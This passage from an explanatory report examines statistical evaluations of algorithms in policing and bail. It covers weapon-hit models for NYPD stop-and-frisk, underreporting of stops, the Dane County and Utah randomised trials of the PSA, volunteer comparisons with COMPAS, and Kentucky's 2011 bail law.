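Here *yᵢ* is 1 if officers found a weapon during stop *i* and 0 if they didn't, and *dᵢ* is the stop's distance in kilometres. A stop one kilometre away gets a weight of 0.61, and one three kilometres away gets only 0.01.

The model also included every pair of variables in combination, for a total of 7,705 variables, since a suspicious object might mean something different in a subway station than in a housing project. The researchers trained the model on 301,513 stops from 2009 and 2010 and tested it on 288,158 from 2011 and 2012. Its AUC was 0.83, well above the 0.707 of the New York bail algorithm, and its predicted rates matched the actual rates across precincts, ages and races. A random forest did equally well.

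Officers found a weapon in about 3% of the test stops. The model estimated that 43% of the stops had less than a 1% chance of finding one, and 19% had less than a 0.5% chance. Most of the weapons were knives. Guns made up 12% of the weapons found from 2008 to 2012, and the model gave 95% of the test stops less than a 1% chance of finding a gun. A smaller share of stops for suspected drug offences, 12%, had less than a 1% chance of finding drugs.

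Courts have never set a percentage for reasonable suspicion. Goel and colleagues leave the legal question open, but they think so many stops below 1% suggest that officers often failed to meet the standard. An analysis in the court case *Floyd v. City of New York* sorted the reasons officers ticked by hand into adequate and inadequate, and classed only 5% of all stops as unjustified.

The figure of 43% depends on what the form leaves out. Suppose 1,000 stops each have a predicted 0.7% chance of finding a weapon, and officers find 7. If the officers noticed something useful that isn't on the form, the real chance may have been 5% for some of these people and almost nothing for the rest. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they could have overestimated the number of stops with very little chance of finding a weapon. They could also have underestimated it, because the same extra information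 might show that many stops rated at 2% or 3% had almost no chance either. They add that the NYPD designed the form to capture what it considers important, and that an officer who can't put a reason into words has a weak legal case for the stop.

### Keeping only the most promising stops

Goel and colleagues then ranked the test stops by the predicted chance of finding a weapon and counted the weapons that officers had found in the highest-ranked stops. The table applies their percentages to 1,000 stops in which officers find 30 weapons.

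| Stops kept, most promising first | Weapons found | Share of all weapons | Stops per weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 15 | 50% | 4 |
| 100 | 17 | 58% | 6 |
| 500 | 26 | 87% | 19 |
| 580 | 27 | 90% | 21 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 100% | 33 |

The police could have found half of the weapons by making only the most promising 6% of their weapon stops. In every 1,000 stops, the 420 least promising found only 3 weapons in total. To find most of the guns, the police would have needed to make the 12% of stops that a separate model rated most likely to find a gun. Dropping the least promising stops would also have made the group of people stopped more racially balanced, since Black people made up 61% of those stopped in all weapon stops but 44% in the most promising tenth.

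These figures count weapons that officers actually found, so they reflect whatever the officers noticed, even if the form left it out. But they don't show that the model is a better judge than the officers, because officers might have chosen fairly well if they had been told to make only their best 6% of stops.

The end of 2013 provides a rough test of how well officers chose which stops to cut. The courts had ruled against the NYPD, and the city had elected a mayor who opposed stop-and-frisk. Officers made 3,985 weapon stops in the last four months of the year, compared with 33,683 in the same months of 2012. Their hit rate rose from 3% to 11%. If they had cut stops at random, the rate should have stayed at about 3%. Goel and colleagues estimate that the 3,985 stops their model ranked highest would have had a hit rate of 17%.

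Officers therefore seem to have known a good deal about which stops were worth making, though the model's selection was better. The number of weapons they found fell from about 1,000 to about 440, while the model's selection would have found about 680. The comparison is rough because other things may have changed between the two years, including how many people carried weapons.

### Points for an officer to add up

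An officer can't work through 7,705 variables during a stop, so Goel and colleagues looked for a short rule, like the bail rule that uses only age and missed court dates. They fitted a smaller regression with the precinct, the type of location (public housing, public transit or neither) and the 18 specific reasons on the form, leaving out the two boxes marked "other". They didn't let any reason lower the predicted chance of a weapon. Thirteen of the 18 reasons, including furtive movements, then received a weight of zero. They rounded the other five weights to whole numbers.

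| Points | Reason for the stop | Weight before rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Suspicious object | 2.6 |
| 1 | Sights and sounds of crime | 0.8 |
| 1 | Suspicious bulge | 0.6 |
| 0 | Report from a witness | 0.1 |
| 0 | Investigation already under way | 0.1 |

The officer adds up the points and makes the stop only if the total reaches the threshold for that area. To set the thresholds, the department first chooses a single standard, *T*, for the whole city. The regression gives each precinct a weight *b* and each type of location a weight *c*, so a stop meets the standard when

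points + *b* + *c* ≥ *T*, or equivalently, points ≥ *T* − *b* − *c*

The right-hand side is the same for every stop in an area, so the department can calculate it in advance. If it is 2, a suspicious object is enough by itself, but a suspicious bulge must be combined with sights and sounds of crime. Officers usually patrol one area during a shift, so they would have only one threshold to remember.

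With this rule, the police could have found half of the weapons by making 8% of their weapon stops, compared with 6% under the full model. Rounding the weights made almost no difference.

When Goel and colleagues tried a rule with the same threshold everywhere, which a city might prefer for legal or political reasons, it performed considerably worse than the rule whose thresholds varied by location. The varying thresholds were highest in high-crime neighbourhoods where most residents were Black or Hispanic, because officers there had made so many stops that found nothing. Perhaps a suspicious object is a weaker sign of a weapon in those places, or perhaps officers there were quicker to call an object suspicious. In many areas, particularly in lower Manhattan, the threshold was zero, so officers would have made the same stops as before.

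### What the records can evaluate

Under both versions of the policy, an officer decides as usual whether to stop someone, then checks the score, which can only be used to cancel a stop. Researchers therefore know what happened in every stop the policy would keep or cancel, so they can evaluate it without imputation.

Contraction also avoids imputation, but in bail it can only test policies that jail more people. Stop-and-frisk records make it easy to test policies that stop fewer people. Reformers who want less coercion can therefore get much firmer evidence from police records than from bail records.

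Officers first choose whom to stop and then whom to frisk, so two layers of selection affect any policy that adds stops or frisks.

| Person | What the records contain | Proposed change | What evaluating it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped and frisked | The circumstances, and whether the officer found a weapon | Leave the person alone | Counting |
| Stopped but not frisked | The circumstances | Frisk the person | Imputation or bounds |
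| Never stopped | Nothing | Stop the person | Data from another source |

Most weapon stops include a frisk, but those that don't make it uncertain how many of the people stopped were armed. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) uses 376,488 weapon stops from 2008 to 2012, about half as many as Goel and colleagues found in those years. Officers frisked or searched 325,800 of these people and found weapons on 10,885, or 3.3%. The share of everyone stopped who was carrying a weapon is therefore between 2.9%, if none of the other 50,688 people had one, and 16.4%, if all of them did. Goel and colleagues count a stop without a frisk as a stop that found no weapon. That is correct for working out how many weapons the police would fail to find if they didn't make the stop, but it isn't evidence that the person was unarmed.

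Across all kinds of stop, officers did not frisk 44% of the people they stopped, so more outcomes have to be imputed. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) describes a 33-variable model trained only on people whom officers had frisked. It had an AUC of 0.79 on frisked people who were not in the training data. The researchers then applied it to all of the roughly 1.1 million stops in 2011 and 2012. Its predictions for people whom officers had not frisked are imputations, and they rely on the same assumption as in bail.

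Even worst-case bounds are unavailable for people whom officers never stopped, because nobody recorded who they were or how many there were. Pierson, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2017), in *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination*, analysed 2.7 million stops with a method that they could apply directly to frisk decisions but had to extend to study stop decisions.

A model trained on stops may also be badly wrong about people who weren't stopped. Suppose a quarter of the stops for a suspicious object find a weapon. The share of all New Yorkers carrying such objects who are armed may be different, because officers may have stopped only those who also seemed nervous. *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (2018) points out that the people in the stop records are unrepresentative of the city, partly because police presence and practice vary by precinct.

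### Reasons written after the stop

A bail algorithm uses age, charges and past court dates, which don't come from the judge, while the stop model relies partly on the officer's own account of why the stop was reasonable. Officers must suspect a specific crime before they stop someone, but they fill in the form afterwards, when they already know what they found.

Goel and colleagues cite Fagan and Geller (2014), who found that officers follow "scripts of suspicion" when they justify stops on the form. If officers tick "furtive movements" out of habit, the box will be a weak predictor of who is armed, which fits its weight of zero in the short rule. Stock reasons like these add noise and probably make the model less accurate.

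Hindsight would have the opposite effect and make the model look better than it is. Suppose officers made 1,000 stops and found 30 weapons. In 100 of those stops, the officer noticed a suspicious object beforehand, and officers found 10 of the weapons. They found the other 20 in the remaining 900 stops. If officers ticked "suspicious object" in half of those 20 cases only after finding the weapon, the records would show 110 stops for suspicious objects, with 20 weapons found. Under a rule that allowed only those stops, officers would seem to find two-thirds of the weapons, but if they followed it on the street they would find one-third.

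These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how often this happened. It is still a serious concern for the points rule, because "suspicious object" is worth more points than the other two reasons combined. Testing the model on later years doesn't help if officers filled in the form the same way then. Goel and colleagues note that supervisors review the forms, but a supervisor who wasn't at the scene can't easily tell when an officer first noticed an object.

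Timing is also unclear for some of the other reasons. One box covers evasive, false or inconsistent answers to the officer's questions. An officer may have heard those answers before the encounter became a stop, or only afterwards. If the answers came afterwards, the model uses information that the officer didn't have when deciding to make the stop.

Body cameras could settle some of these doubts, since they record events before the officer knows the result. *What Can AI Tell Us About NYPD Street Stops?* (Voigt and Camp, 2026) applies machine learning to NYPD footage, including the words officers use when they ask for permission to search. A similar study could check whether the object listed on the form was visible before the stop. This can't be done for the stops from 2008 to 2012, because New York officers didn't wear cameras then.

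### If the police adopted the rule

Once a score decides whether a stop is allowed, officers have a reason to change what they write. An officer who wants to make a stop could gain three points by describing an ordinary phone as a suspicious object. People who carry knives might also learn to hide them better. Goel and colleagues expect the model to need regular updates as officers' behaviour changes, but updates can't make a box informative again if officers tick it just to reach the threshold.

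The count of weapons also leaves out deterrence. Police might defend stops that find nothing by arguing that frequent stops discourage people from carrying weapons. Goel and colleagues reply that officers gave suspicion of a weapon as their reason for these stops, and that an effective tactic can still be illegal. This answers the legal question well, but a city considering whether to drop 94% of its weapon stops would also want to know whether more people would then carry weapons, which the stop records can't show.

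The records also can't show which officers are good at spotting weapons. The public data don't identify officers, and even if they did, a high hit rate might reflect either skill or assignment, because an officer in a busy subway station meets different people from one who patrols a housing project. Researchers therefore can't look for a minority of officers who do better than the algorithm, as Angelova and colleagues did with bail judges.

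### The records as test data for machine learning

Because the data are public, large and detailed, computer scientists have used them to test methods that have little to do with policing. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists* presents a method for finding the best short chain of if-then rules for a dataset, with weapon stops as one example. The 2022 survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* lists five fairness studies that used the stop records.

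*WILDS* (2020) introduces a collection of datasets for testing whether models still work under distribution shift, when the data they are applied to differ from their training data. The researchers considered including 621,696 weapon stops, each described by 29 features. Their models performed worse for Black and Hispanic pedestrians than for white pedestrians, and performance also varied by location.

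The researchers attributed this gap to noisier data for the worst-served groups, possibly because of biased policing. If officers stop one group on weaker grounds, the reasons they write down will be less useful for predicting who has a weapon, and no training method can recover information missing from the form. The usual explanation, that the model has seen too few examples of a group, didn't fit, since Black and Hispanic people made up over 90% of the stops and training a model only on the worst-served groups didn't help. The researchers left the stops out of the official benchmark, and they say they oppose stop-and-frisk, including any version improved by machine learning.

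### Stops that never reach the records

New York police now report far fewer stops, under 30,000 in 2025 according to a department statement in the Queens Eagle. But the NYPD Monitor, whom a federal court appointed to oversee the department's stops, estimated in October 2026 that officers had failed to properly report more than 5,500 stops in 2025, or 18% of the total.

This figure replaced a higher one in the monitor's original report. The Legal Aid Society's *NYPD Continues to Flout Oversight, Fails to Report Almost 10K Stops* publicised that report, and Lau (2026) repeated the higher figure in *NYPD is underreporting stop-and-frisks, says monitor* two days after the monitor published the correction.

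The estimate comes from an audit of body-camera videos. The Star-Revue explains that New York police divide encounters into three levels. Level 1 requires no suspicion, level 2 requires some, and level 3 is a stop on reasonable suspicion. An officer who labels a stop as level 1 or 2 may never file a stop report. The monitor's team watched a fixed number of videos from each category and found that officers had filed no report for 26% of the stops in that sample. The team reweighted the results to match the mix of encounters across the city, which lowered the figure to 18%.

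Other audits have found similar gaps. NYPD Monitor's *Compliance Snapshot of NYPD’s Stop, Frisk, and Search Practices* (2026) reports that 29% of the audited stops in the third quarter of 2025 had no stop report. Mislabelling only partly explains these gaps, because officers filed no report for 23% of the people in encounters they themselves had classed as stops, according to ISLG's *An Examination of NYPD Stop and Frisk Practices* (2025). None of these audits can include stops that officers made with their cameras off.

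Until recently, researchers had almost no data on the lower levels. The Thurgood Marshall Institute's *Analyzing the first year of NYC police encounter data* notes that most investigative encounters went unreported before July 2024, when a city law began to require data on all three levels. Researchers can now see more of the encounters that come before a stop, but they still have no data on people whom officers watched and left alone.

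Unreported stops add another layer of selection to any study of these records. The Brooklyn Eagle's *Monitor* (2021) reported that an earlier monitor, Peter Zimroth, warned that they might make statistical analyses of racial disparities unreliable. Their effect on the hit rate depends on which stops are missing. Officers who find a weapon usually make an arrest that they have to explain, so the missing stops are probably mostly ones that found nothing. Suppose the records show 1,000 stops and 30 weapons, and officers left out another 220 stops, or 18% of the total, that found none. The true hit rate is then 2.5% instead of 3%, and the 60 most promising stops are 5% of the total instead of 6%. The case for cutting stops would then be stronger than it looks from the records.

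Comparisons over time are less reliable because officers don't report the same share of stops each year. They reported 60% of stops in 2022 and 82% in 2024, according to the monitor's reweighted figures. If they made 1,000 stops each year, found a weapon in 30 of them and reported all 30, the recorded hit rate would fall from 5% to 3.7% even though only the reporting had changed.

The same problem could affect the rise in the hit rate at the end of 2013, since officers under pressure to make fewer stops may have just reported fewer. No audit covers those months, but the monitor's worst year gives a rough idea of how large the effect could be. If officers had left out 40% of their stops in late 2013, and none of those stops had found a weapon, the true hit rate would have been about 6.6% instead of 11%, still twice the rate for late 2012. Underreporting could explain the whole rise only if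 officers had left out nearly three-quarters of their stops, so they probably did become more selective.

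## Randomised trials in courts and tests with volunteers

Few courts have agreed to show judges a risk score in some cases, chosen at random, and withhold it in the rest.

### Philadelphia's bail guidelines

John Goldkamp and Michael Gottfredson ran an early trial in Philadelphia in 1981. Sixteen judges decided 1,920 cases. Half of the judges received guidelines, and the others decided as before. The guidelines were a grid that combined the seriousness of the charge with a points score for risk. Each cell gave a suggested decision, either release without payment or a range of bail amounts. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, name this trial and the Manhattan Bail Project of the 1960s as forerunners of their own work.

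Judges with the guidelines treated similar defendants more alike. There was little sign that the people they released came to court more often or were arrested less.

The trial was effectively smaller than the number of cases suggests, because it randomised judges. Suppose judges' release rates typically differ from the average by 10 percentage points. The average rates of two groups of eight judges would often differ by 5 points by chance, and adding more cases per judge wouldn't reduce that difference. Randomising cases avoids this problem, because each judge decides some cases with the score and others without it.

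### The Dane County trial

Dane County, Wisconsin, randomised cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. A clerk gave each new case the next number in sequence, and court staff printed the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) for the judge only if the number was even. Prosecutors couldn't see the pending numbers, so they couldn't steer a case into either group.

The printout showed scores from 1 to 6 for the risks of failure to appear and of a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent arrest. A local formula turned these into a recommendation for cash bail or a signature bond, which requires a promise to return to court but no payment. The printout also listed the criminal history behind the scores, so the trial tested all of this information together.

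In both groups, the judge read a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. Defence lawyers sometimes described the person's job, family and time in the area, and prosecutors sometimes added details about the arrest or the person's record. The judge therefore knew a good deal that the PSA doesn't use.

Imai and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial's first year, with 12 months of follow-up. Their counts give these percentages.

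| | Without the score (943 cases) | With the score (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Failure to appear | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New arrest | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| New violent arrest | 5.2% | 6.3% |

Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The score did seem to change who got which decision, since judges agreed with its recommendation in 75.5% of cases when they saw it and 69.9% when they didn't. Imai and colleagues also found hints that it made judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores, but this evidence is weak because the sample included only 400 women.

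*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reported on the full trial. Seeing the score moved judges' decisions modestly towards the recommendations. For example, among people with a score of 5 for new arrests, 45% received a signature bond when the judge saw the score, compared with 58% when the judge didn't. Most of this difference was a shift to bail of $500 or less. But 28% of people whose judges were given the score were arrested again, compared with 27% of the others. The score made no significant difference to missed court dates, violent arrests, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

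Danser and colleagues offer two explanations that they consider likely but not certain. One is that the PSA predicted poorly in Dane County, where people with high scores for failure to appear missed court only a little more often than people with low scores. The other is that bail had little effect. They estimate that the choice of bail terms would change the behaviour of only about 5% of the people arrested.

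If that estimate is right, the score had little chance of changing outcomes. Suppose the score changes the judge's decision in 6 of every 100 cases, and the new decision changes how 5% of those people behave. Only 3 people in every 1,000 would then behave differently, which is too few for a trial of this size to detect.

County staff were to start printing the PSA for every eligible defendant in custody on January 3, 2020, four years before the trial's final report, according to the county memo *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019).

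### Judge alone, judge with score, score alone

A score might improve decisions without changing the overall rate of bail if judges demand bail from riskier people and stop demanding it from safer ones. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) developed a way to measure this and applied it to the interim data from Dane County. They compared decisions made by the judge alone, by the judge with the score, and by the score alone.

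Let *Y* = 1 if a person would miss court after receiving a signature bond. A decision is wrong if the person receives a signature bond and *Y* = 1, or if the judge demands cash bail and *Y* = 0. The total cost of the errors is

*R* = Pr(signature bond, *Y* = 1) + ℓ × Pr(cash bail, *Y* = 0)

Here ℓ is the weight given to a needless demand for bail, relative to a weight of 1 for a signature bond that goes wrong. If ℓ is 1, *R* is the share of decisions that are wrong. The same formula works for new arrests.

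Nobody knows how many bail demands were needless, with or without the score. But randomisation shows the difference between the two groups, because both should contain the same share of people who would come to court after a signature bond. If judges who see the score give signature bonds to fewer of these people, they must be demanding needless bail from more of them.

In the counts that Imai and colleagues published, 51.6% of people in the group without scores received a signature bond and came to court, compared with 51.1% in the group with scores. Needless bail was therefore about 0.6 percentage points more common with the score. Signature bonds followed by a missed court date were 0.2 points more common, which brings the total to 0.8 points more errors. That is far too small to distinguish from zero. (Ben-Michael and colleagues used a revised dataset in which 18% of people missed court,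 not 29%, so their own estimates differ.)

This calculation assumes that the score affects defendants' behaviour only through the judge's choice between a signature bond and cash bail. But the score may also have influenced judges' orders for drug testing or monitoring, which the analysis ignores. The lawyers on both sides saw the score too, so a defendant could have heard about it.

### Bounds for the score alone

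Comparing the score alone with the judge is harder, because the score alone never decided a defendant's bail in the trial. For each of the 943 cases in which the judge didn't see the score, researchers know what the score recommended, but not always what would have happened if the court had followed it.

| | Score recommends signature bond | Score recommends cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge gives signature bond | 510 | 195 |
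| Judge demands cash bail | 89 | 149 |

Cases in which the score and the judge agree cancel out, as in Guerdan and colleagues' method, leaving the 195 and the 89. The records show how many of the 195 missed court. Call that number *n*. Nobody knows how many of the 89 would have missed court after a signature bond. Call that *f*. The score makes 195 − *n* + *f* errors in these cases and the judge makes *n* + 89 − *f*, so the score makes

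106 − 2*n* + 2*f*

more errors than the judge. If 39 of the 195 missed court, for example, the score makes between 28 and 206 more errors, depending on *f*. It loses to the judge even if *f* is zero, although a lead of 28 in 943 cases could still be luck.

With only these cases, the range is about 19 percentage points wide. Randomisation narrows it to at most 15, because judges who saw the score demanded bail less often when it recommended a signature bond, so outcomes are known for more of the people who got that recommendation. The bounds narrow for the same reason when a lenient and a strict judge share a rota.

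A preprint, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), gives detailed results. Showing judges the score made no significant difference to the share of wrong decisions, for any of the three outcomes. The score alone would have produced substantially more needless bail than the judge alone. When both kinds of error counted equally, its overall error rate was significantly higher for violent arrests, but not for missed court dates or for new arrests in general. (The preprint's introduction also calls the difference for missed court dates significant, which its detailed results don't support.)

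The researchers then varied ℓ from 0.01 to 100. The judge alone was clearly better if a needless demand for bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed court date, or at least 0.35 times as bad as a violent arrest. Below those values, neither the judge nor the score was clearly better.

They also looked for cases in which judges should see the score. The best rule would have shown it only for people who had a flag for violence and fairly high scores for both missed court dates and new arrests. This would have reduced the share of wrong decisions by about 1 percentage point compared with never showing the score.

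Giving both errors equal weight strongly favours lenience when the outcome is rare. Without the score, judges demanded bail from 238 people. Those demands reduce the total number of errors on violent arrests only if more than half of the 238 would have been arrested for violence after a signature bond. Only about 5% of all defendants were arrested for violence, so giving everyone a signature bond would almost certainly have produced fewer errors than either the judges or the score. The judges' better result on violent arrests therefore reflects their being less strict more than an ability to spot dangerous people.

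Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested a language model, Llama3, on the same cases. They told it to act as a Dane County judge, gave it the 12 facts that go into the PSA and asked for a decision with a reason. The model required needless bail much more often than the judge did, overall and in every subgroup by race and sex. Llama3 dates from 2024 and is much weaker than current models, and the researchers didn't train it on court outcomes or adjust how strict it was. The test shows that it is dangerous to ask a general-purpose model for a bail decision without checking how strict it is, but not how well a newer or specially trained model would do.

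### A trial where the judges were stricter than the score

The same research group ran a larger trial of the PSA in four Utah counties. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 first arrests from that trial. Utah judges make the first release decision from a file, without a hearing. They read the charges and the officer's account of the arrest, and can look up the defendant's criminal history online. Half of the defendants, chosen at random, had the PSA in their file.

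These judges were much stricter than the score. In 52.7% of all cases decided without it, they demanded bail but the score recommended release without bail. That share fell to 46.1% in cases decided with it. Their overall rate of release without bail rose from 18.3% to 23.6%, too large a change to be due to chance.

Based on the published percentages, about 16% of people in the group without scores were arrested again within two years, compared with 17% in the group with scores. That difference could be due to chance, but a real increase of 2 percentage points is also possible. In Utah, the score led judges to release more people without bail, with no clear rise in arrests.

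Because the judges decided from a file, the researchers could also obtain nearly everything the judges saw. They used a language model to turn the officers' accounts into numbers that a statistical model could use. This makes it more plausible that people with similar files but different decisions are comparable, as long as the data also include whatever the judges looked up online.

That assumption allowed them to examine a weakness in the Dane County measure, which counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would be arrested after release without it, even if bail wouldn't prevent the arrest. They divide defendants into four types:

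- people who would not be arrested under either decision
- people who would be arrested only if released without bail
- people who would be arrested only if the judge demanded bail
- people who would be arrested under either decision

Bail prevents an arrest only for the second type. The researchers don't know which type each person is, but they can still estimate a policy's average result if they place certain limits on how the costs combine.

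No policy was best under every set of assumptions about harm. Judges with the score tended to do better than judges without it when the researchers treated bail as more harmful, as one would expect when the score makes judges more lenient.

### Why the New York algorithm beat judges

Kleinberg and colleagues found that an algorithm could have cut missed court dates in New York by about a quarter without jailing more people. In Dane County, a risk score did not improve judges' decisions, and decisions based on the score alone were no better than the judges' own. Several differences between the studies could explain the contrasting results.

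| | New York | Dane County |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Boosted trees, fitted to cases from the same city | Nine-factor points score, with a local formula for recommendations |
| Strictness | Algorithm releases as many people as the judges | Score recommends cash bail for 36% of people, and the judge alone demands it from 25% |
| Stricter decision | Jail | Cash bail, which some people pay |
| Cost of errors | Not needed, because detention or missed court dates stay equal | Needless bail first counts as much as a bad outcome, then more or less |
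| Cases | 554,689 | 1,891 |

The difference in strictness alone could explain the score's poor performance. Suppose the score ranked defendants exactly as the judge did, but recommended bail for another 106 of the 943 people in the group without scores. If 20% of those 106 would miss court after a signature bond, about 21 of the extra recommendations would be correct and 85 would be needless. The score would then make about 64 more errors than the judge, and its error rate would be about 7 percentage points higher.

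A fairer comparison with New York would use the PSA to rank defendants and recommend bail only as often as the judge demanded it. Ben-Michael and colleagues' method could evaluate this rule, as it can any rule that researchers can apply to the recorded cases. The Utah results also support this explanation, because judges there were stricter than the score, and a higher penalty for bail in the evaluation favoured the score.

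The weights assumed for each kind of error matter for the same reason. A county that considers a missed court date much worse than a needless demand for bail can't tell from the Dane County results whether the judge or the score is better. The New York result doesn't depend on such weights.

Sample size could explain why showing judges the score had no measurable benefit. At the judges' release rate, the New York algorithm reduced missed court dates from 113 to 85 per 1,000 defendants. Because it released the same number of people, it also jailed 28 fewer who would have come to court. That is 56 fewer errors per 1,000, or 5.6 percentage points. In Dane County, the comparison between judges with and without the score had a margin of error of about 7 points either way, before adjustments that would narrow it somewhat. An improvement as large as New York's would usually have been too small to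 detect in the interim data.

An improvement as large as the New York gain was unlikely anyway, given how the judges responded. Kleinberg and colleagues simulated judges who obey the algorithm, but in Dane County the score increased judges' agreement with it by only 5.6 percentage points. If no other decisions changed, all of these changes would have had to be improvements to match the New York gain.

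The type of model probably explains less. An ordinary regression achieved most of the gain in New York, and a points score beat most judges in Angelova and colleagues' study. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find mixed evidence that machine learning predicts crime better than older methods. They suggest court records contain too few kinds of information to give complex models much advantage.

A more serious possibility is that the tool fits the local court poorly. Kleinberg and colleagues trained their algorithm on New York cases, whereas the PSA uses the same weights everywhere. If the PSA separated high-risk from low-risk people in Dane County as poorly as Danser and colleagues suspect, it might have done worse than the judge even at an equal rate of bail.

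The stricter decision also means different things. Someone in jail can't miss a court date, but in Dane County, judges who hadn't seen the score demanded bail from 238 people, and 58 of them still missed court. Better predictions are less useful when the decision does little to prevent the outcome.

The Dane County results are therefore evidence against expecting gains like New York's simply from giving judges a score, but they don't refute the claim that an algorithm can rank defendants better than New York's judges did.

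### Volunteers against a commercial score

Other researchers have asked volunteers to predict what past defendants went on to do, using cases with known outcomes. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, compared volunteers with COMPAS, a commercial risk score that many American courts have used. Its maker publishes little about how it works, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that attempts to reconstruct it suggest it is close to an ordinary linear regression.

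Dressel and Farid recruited people online and showed each one short descriptions of 50 defendants from Broward County, Florida. Each description gave the defendant's age, sex, current charge and criminal record. The volunteers predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years, and after each answer they learned whether they were right.

The average volunteer was right about 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. A majority vote among the volunteers who had seen each defendant was right 67% of the time. A simple model that used only age and the number of past convictions also reached about 67%.

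The volunteers' majority vote matched COMPAS, and people often cite this as proof that untrained volunteers are as good as the software. But a bail judge decides alone, so the 62% accuracy of individual volunteers is the more relevant figure. Even so, three points is a small gap between a commercial product and people who had no training and only a few facts.

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result. When they tried three other datasets, algorithms beat volunteers on all of them, and the gap was especially large when volunteers were no longer told whether each answer was right. Algorithms also did better when both were given more risk factors.

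Feedback matters partly because it teaches volunteers how common the outcome is. When Lin and colleagues asked about violent crime, which only about 11% of defendants went on to commit, volunteers without feedback were right about 60% of the time and COMPAS about 89%. Predicting that no defendant would commit a violent crime would also have been right about 89% of the time. The gap therefore arose mainly because volunteers expected far too much violence, and it is weak evidence that COMPAS was good at identifying violent people.

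Real bail judges are more like the volunteers who got no feedback, since they often don't find out what happened to the people they released. Their experience may give them a better sense of how common misconduct is, although hearing about a few terrible cases could distort that sense.

Tests in which volunteers read written summaries measure how well people use recorded facts. They can't show whether judges learn anything useful from a defendant's manner or a relative's promise, because the volunteers see neither. These tests are more like the work of Utah's judges, who decide from a file, than like a hearing where a lawyer argues for release. But volunteers only predict what someone will do, while even Utah's judges must also decide how much risk to accept to keep a person out of jail.

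Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020), in *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants*, asked real judges to sentence a hypothetical defendant in a written case, and varied whether he was poor and whether the judges saw a risk assessment. The assessment made judges more likely to choose prison or jail for a poor defendant and less likely to choose it for a wealthier one. The study concerned sentencing, and the decisions had no real consequences, but it shows that the same risk information can change judges' decisions in opposite directions depending on whether the defendant is poor. An average effect near zero, like the one in Dane County, could hide opposite effects like these.

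## What happened where courts adopted risk scores

Most courts that adopt a risk score give it to all their judges at once, so researchers have to compare cases from before and after the change, or cases the change affected with cases it didn't. Kentucky is especially useful to study because one agency runs pretrial services in all 120 counties, and in 2011 the state told judges how to act on a score that many of them already used.

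### Kentucky's 2011 law

Kentucky judges usually make the first bail decision by telephone. Within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival at jail, a pretrial officer describes the case to a judge, who decides in a few minutes without seeing the defendant or hearing from a prosecutor. From 2006 to mid-2013, the officer also calculated the Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment, a score that predicted whether the defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. In the version used from March 2011, twelve yes-or-no questions gave a total between 0 and 24. For example, a pending case added 7 points and a past felony conviction added 1. The judge heard only whether the risk was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more).

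Before June 2011, the officer and the judge did not have to discuss the defendant's risk level. House Bill 463, which took effect on June 8 of that year, required judges to consider it. The law also recommended release without money bail for all defendants at the low or moderate level, and made no recommendation for those at the high level. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as brief as "flight risk."

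In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Stevenson (2018) used records of more than a million criminal cases to study what happened after courts adopted risk scores. Judges considerably changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only from 63% to 67%. Failures to appear and new arrests also rose. The changes then faded as judges returned to their old habits.

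If judges had followed the recommendation every time, the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points, according to a brief from the American Constitution Society (2018). (The brief contrasts this with the actual rise of four points, which Stevenson reports for all defendants. The mismatch matters little, because about 90% of cases were low or moderate risk.)

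In the New York simulation, the algorithm jailed 42% fewer people with no increase in missed court dates. In Kentucky, the share of defendants who stayed in jail fell from 37% to 33%, a reduction of about 11%, and both missed court dates and arrests went up.

### Separating the recommendation from the score

A prediction ranks people by risk, and a recommendation adds a judgment about how much risk is acceptable. The same predictions can therefore support very different recommendations. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used the Kentucky law to estimate the effect of a recommendation itself.

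Albright studied about 131,000 first bail decisions between March 18, 2011 and June 30, 2013, when the formula for the score stayed the same. A decision counts as lenient if it doesn't require money. Before the law, judges were lenient in 31% of low- and moderate-risk cases. After the law, that share rose by about 15 percentage points relative to high-risk cases, which had no recommendation, an increase of about half.

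This comparison can't separate the effect of the recommendation from that of any other change that affected only low- and moderate-risk cases. Albright therefore compared people just below and just above the cut-off between moderate and high risk. Someone with 13 points is about as risky as someone with 14, but after the law only the first had a recommendation for leniency. The judge also hears "moderate" for the first and "high" for the second, and people just above the line are more likely to have a past felony conviction (about 60%, compared with 40% just below it). Those differences existed before the law too, so Albright subtracted the earlier gap in lenient bail from the later one. The table gives the gaps in percentage points, with the same calculation for the line between low and moderate risk.

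| Cut-off | Recommendation after the law | Gap before the law | Gap after the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 or 14 points (moderate or high) | Only below the line | 6.5 | 12.7 | 6.2 |
| 5 or 6 points (low or moderate) | On both sides | 7.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

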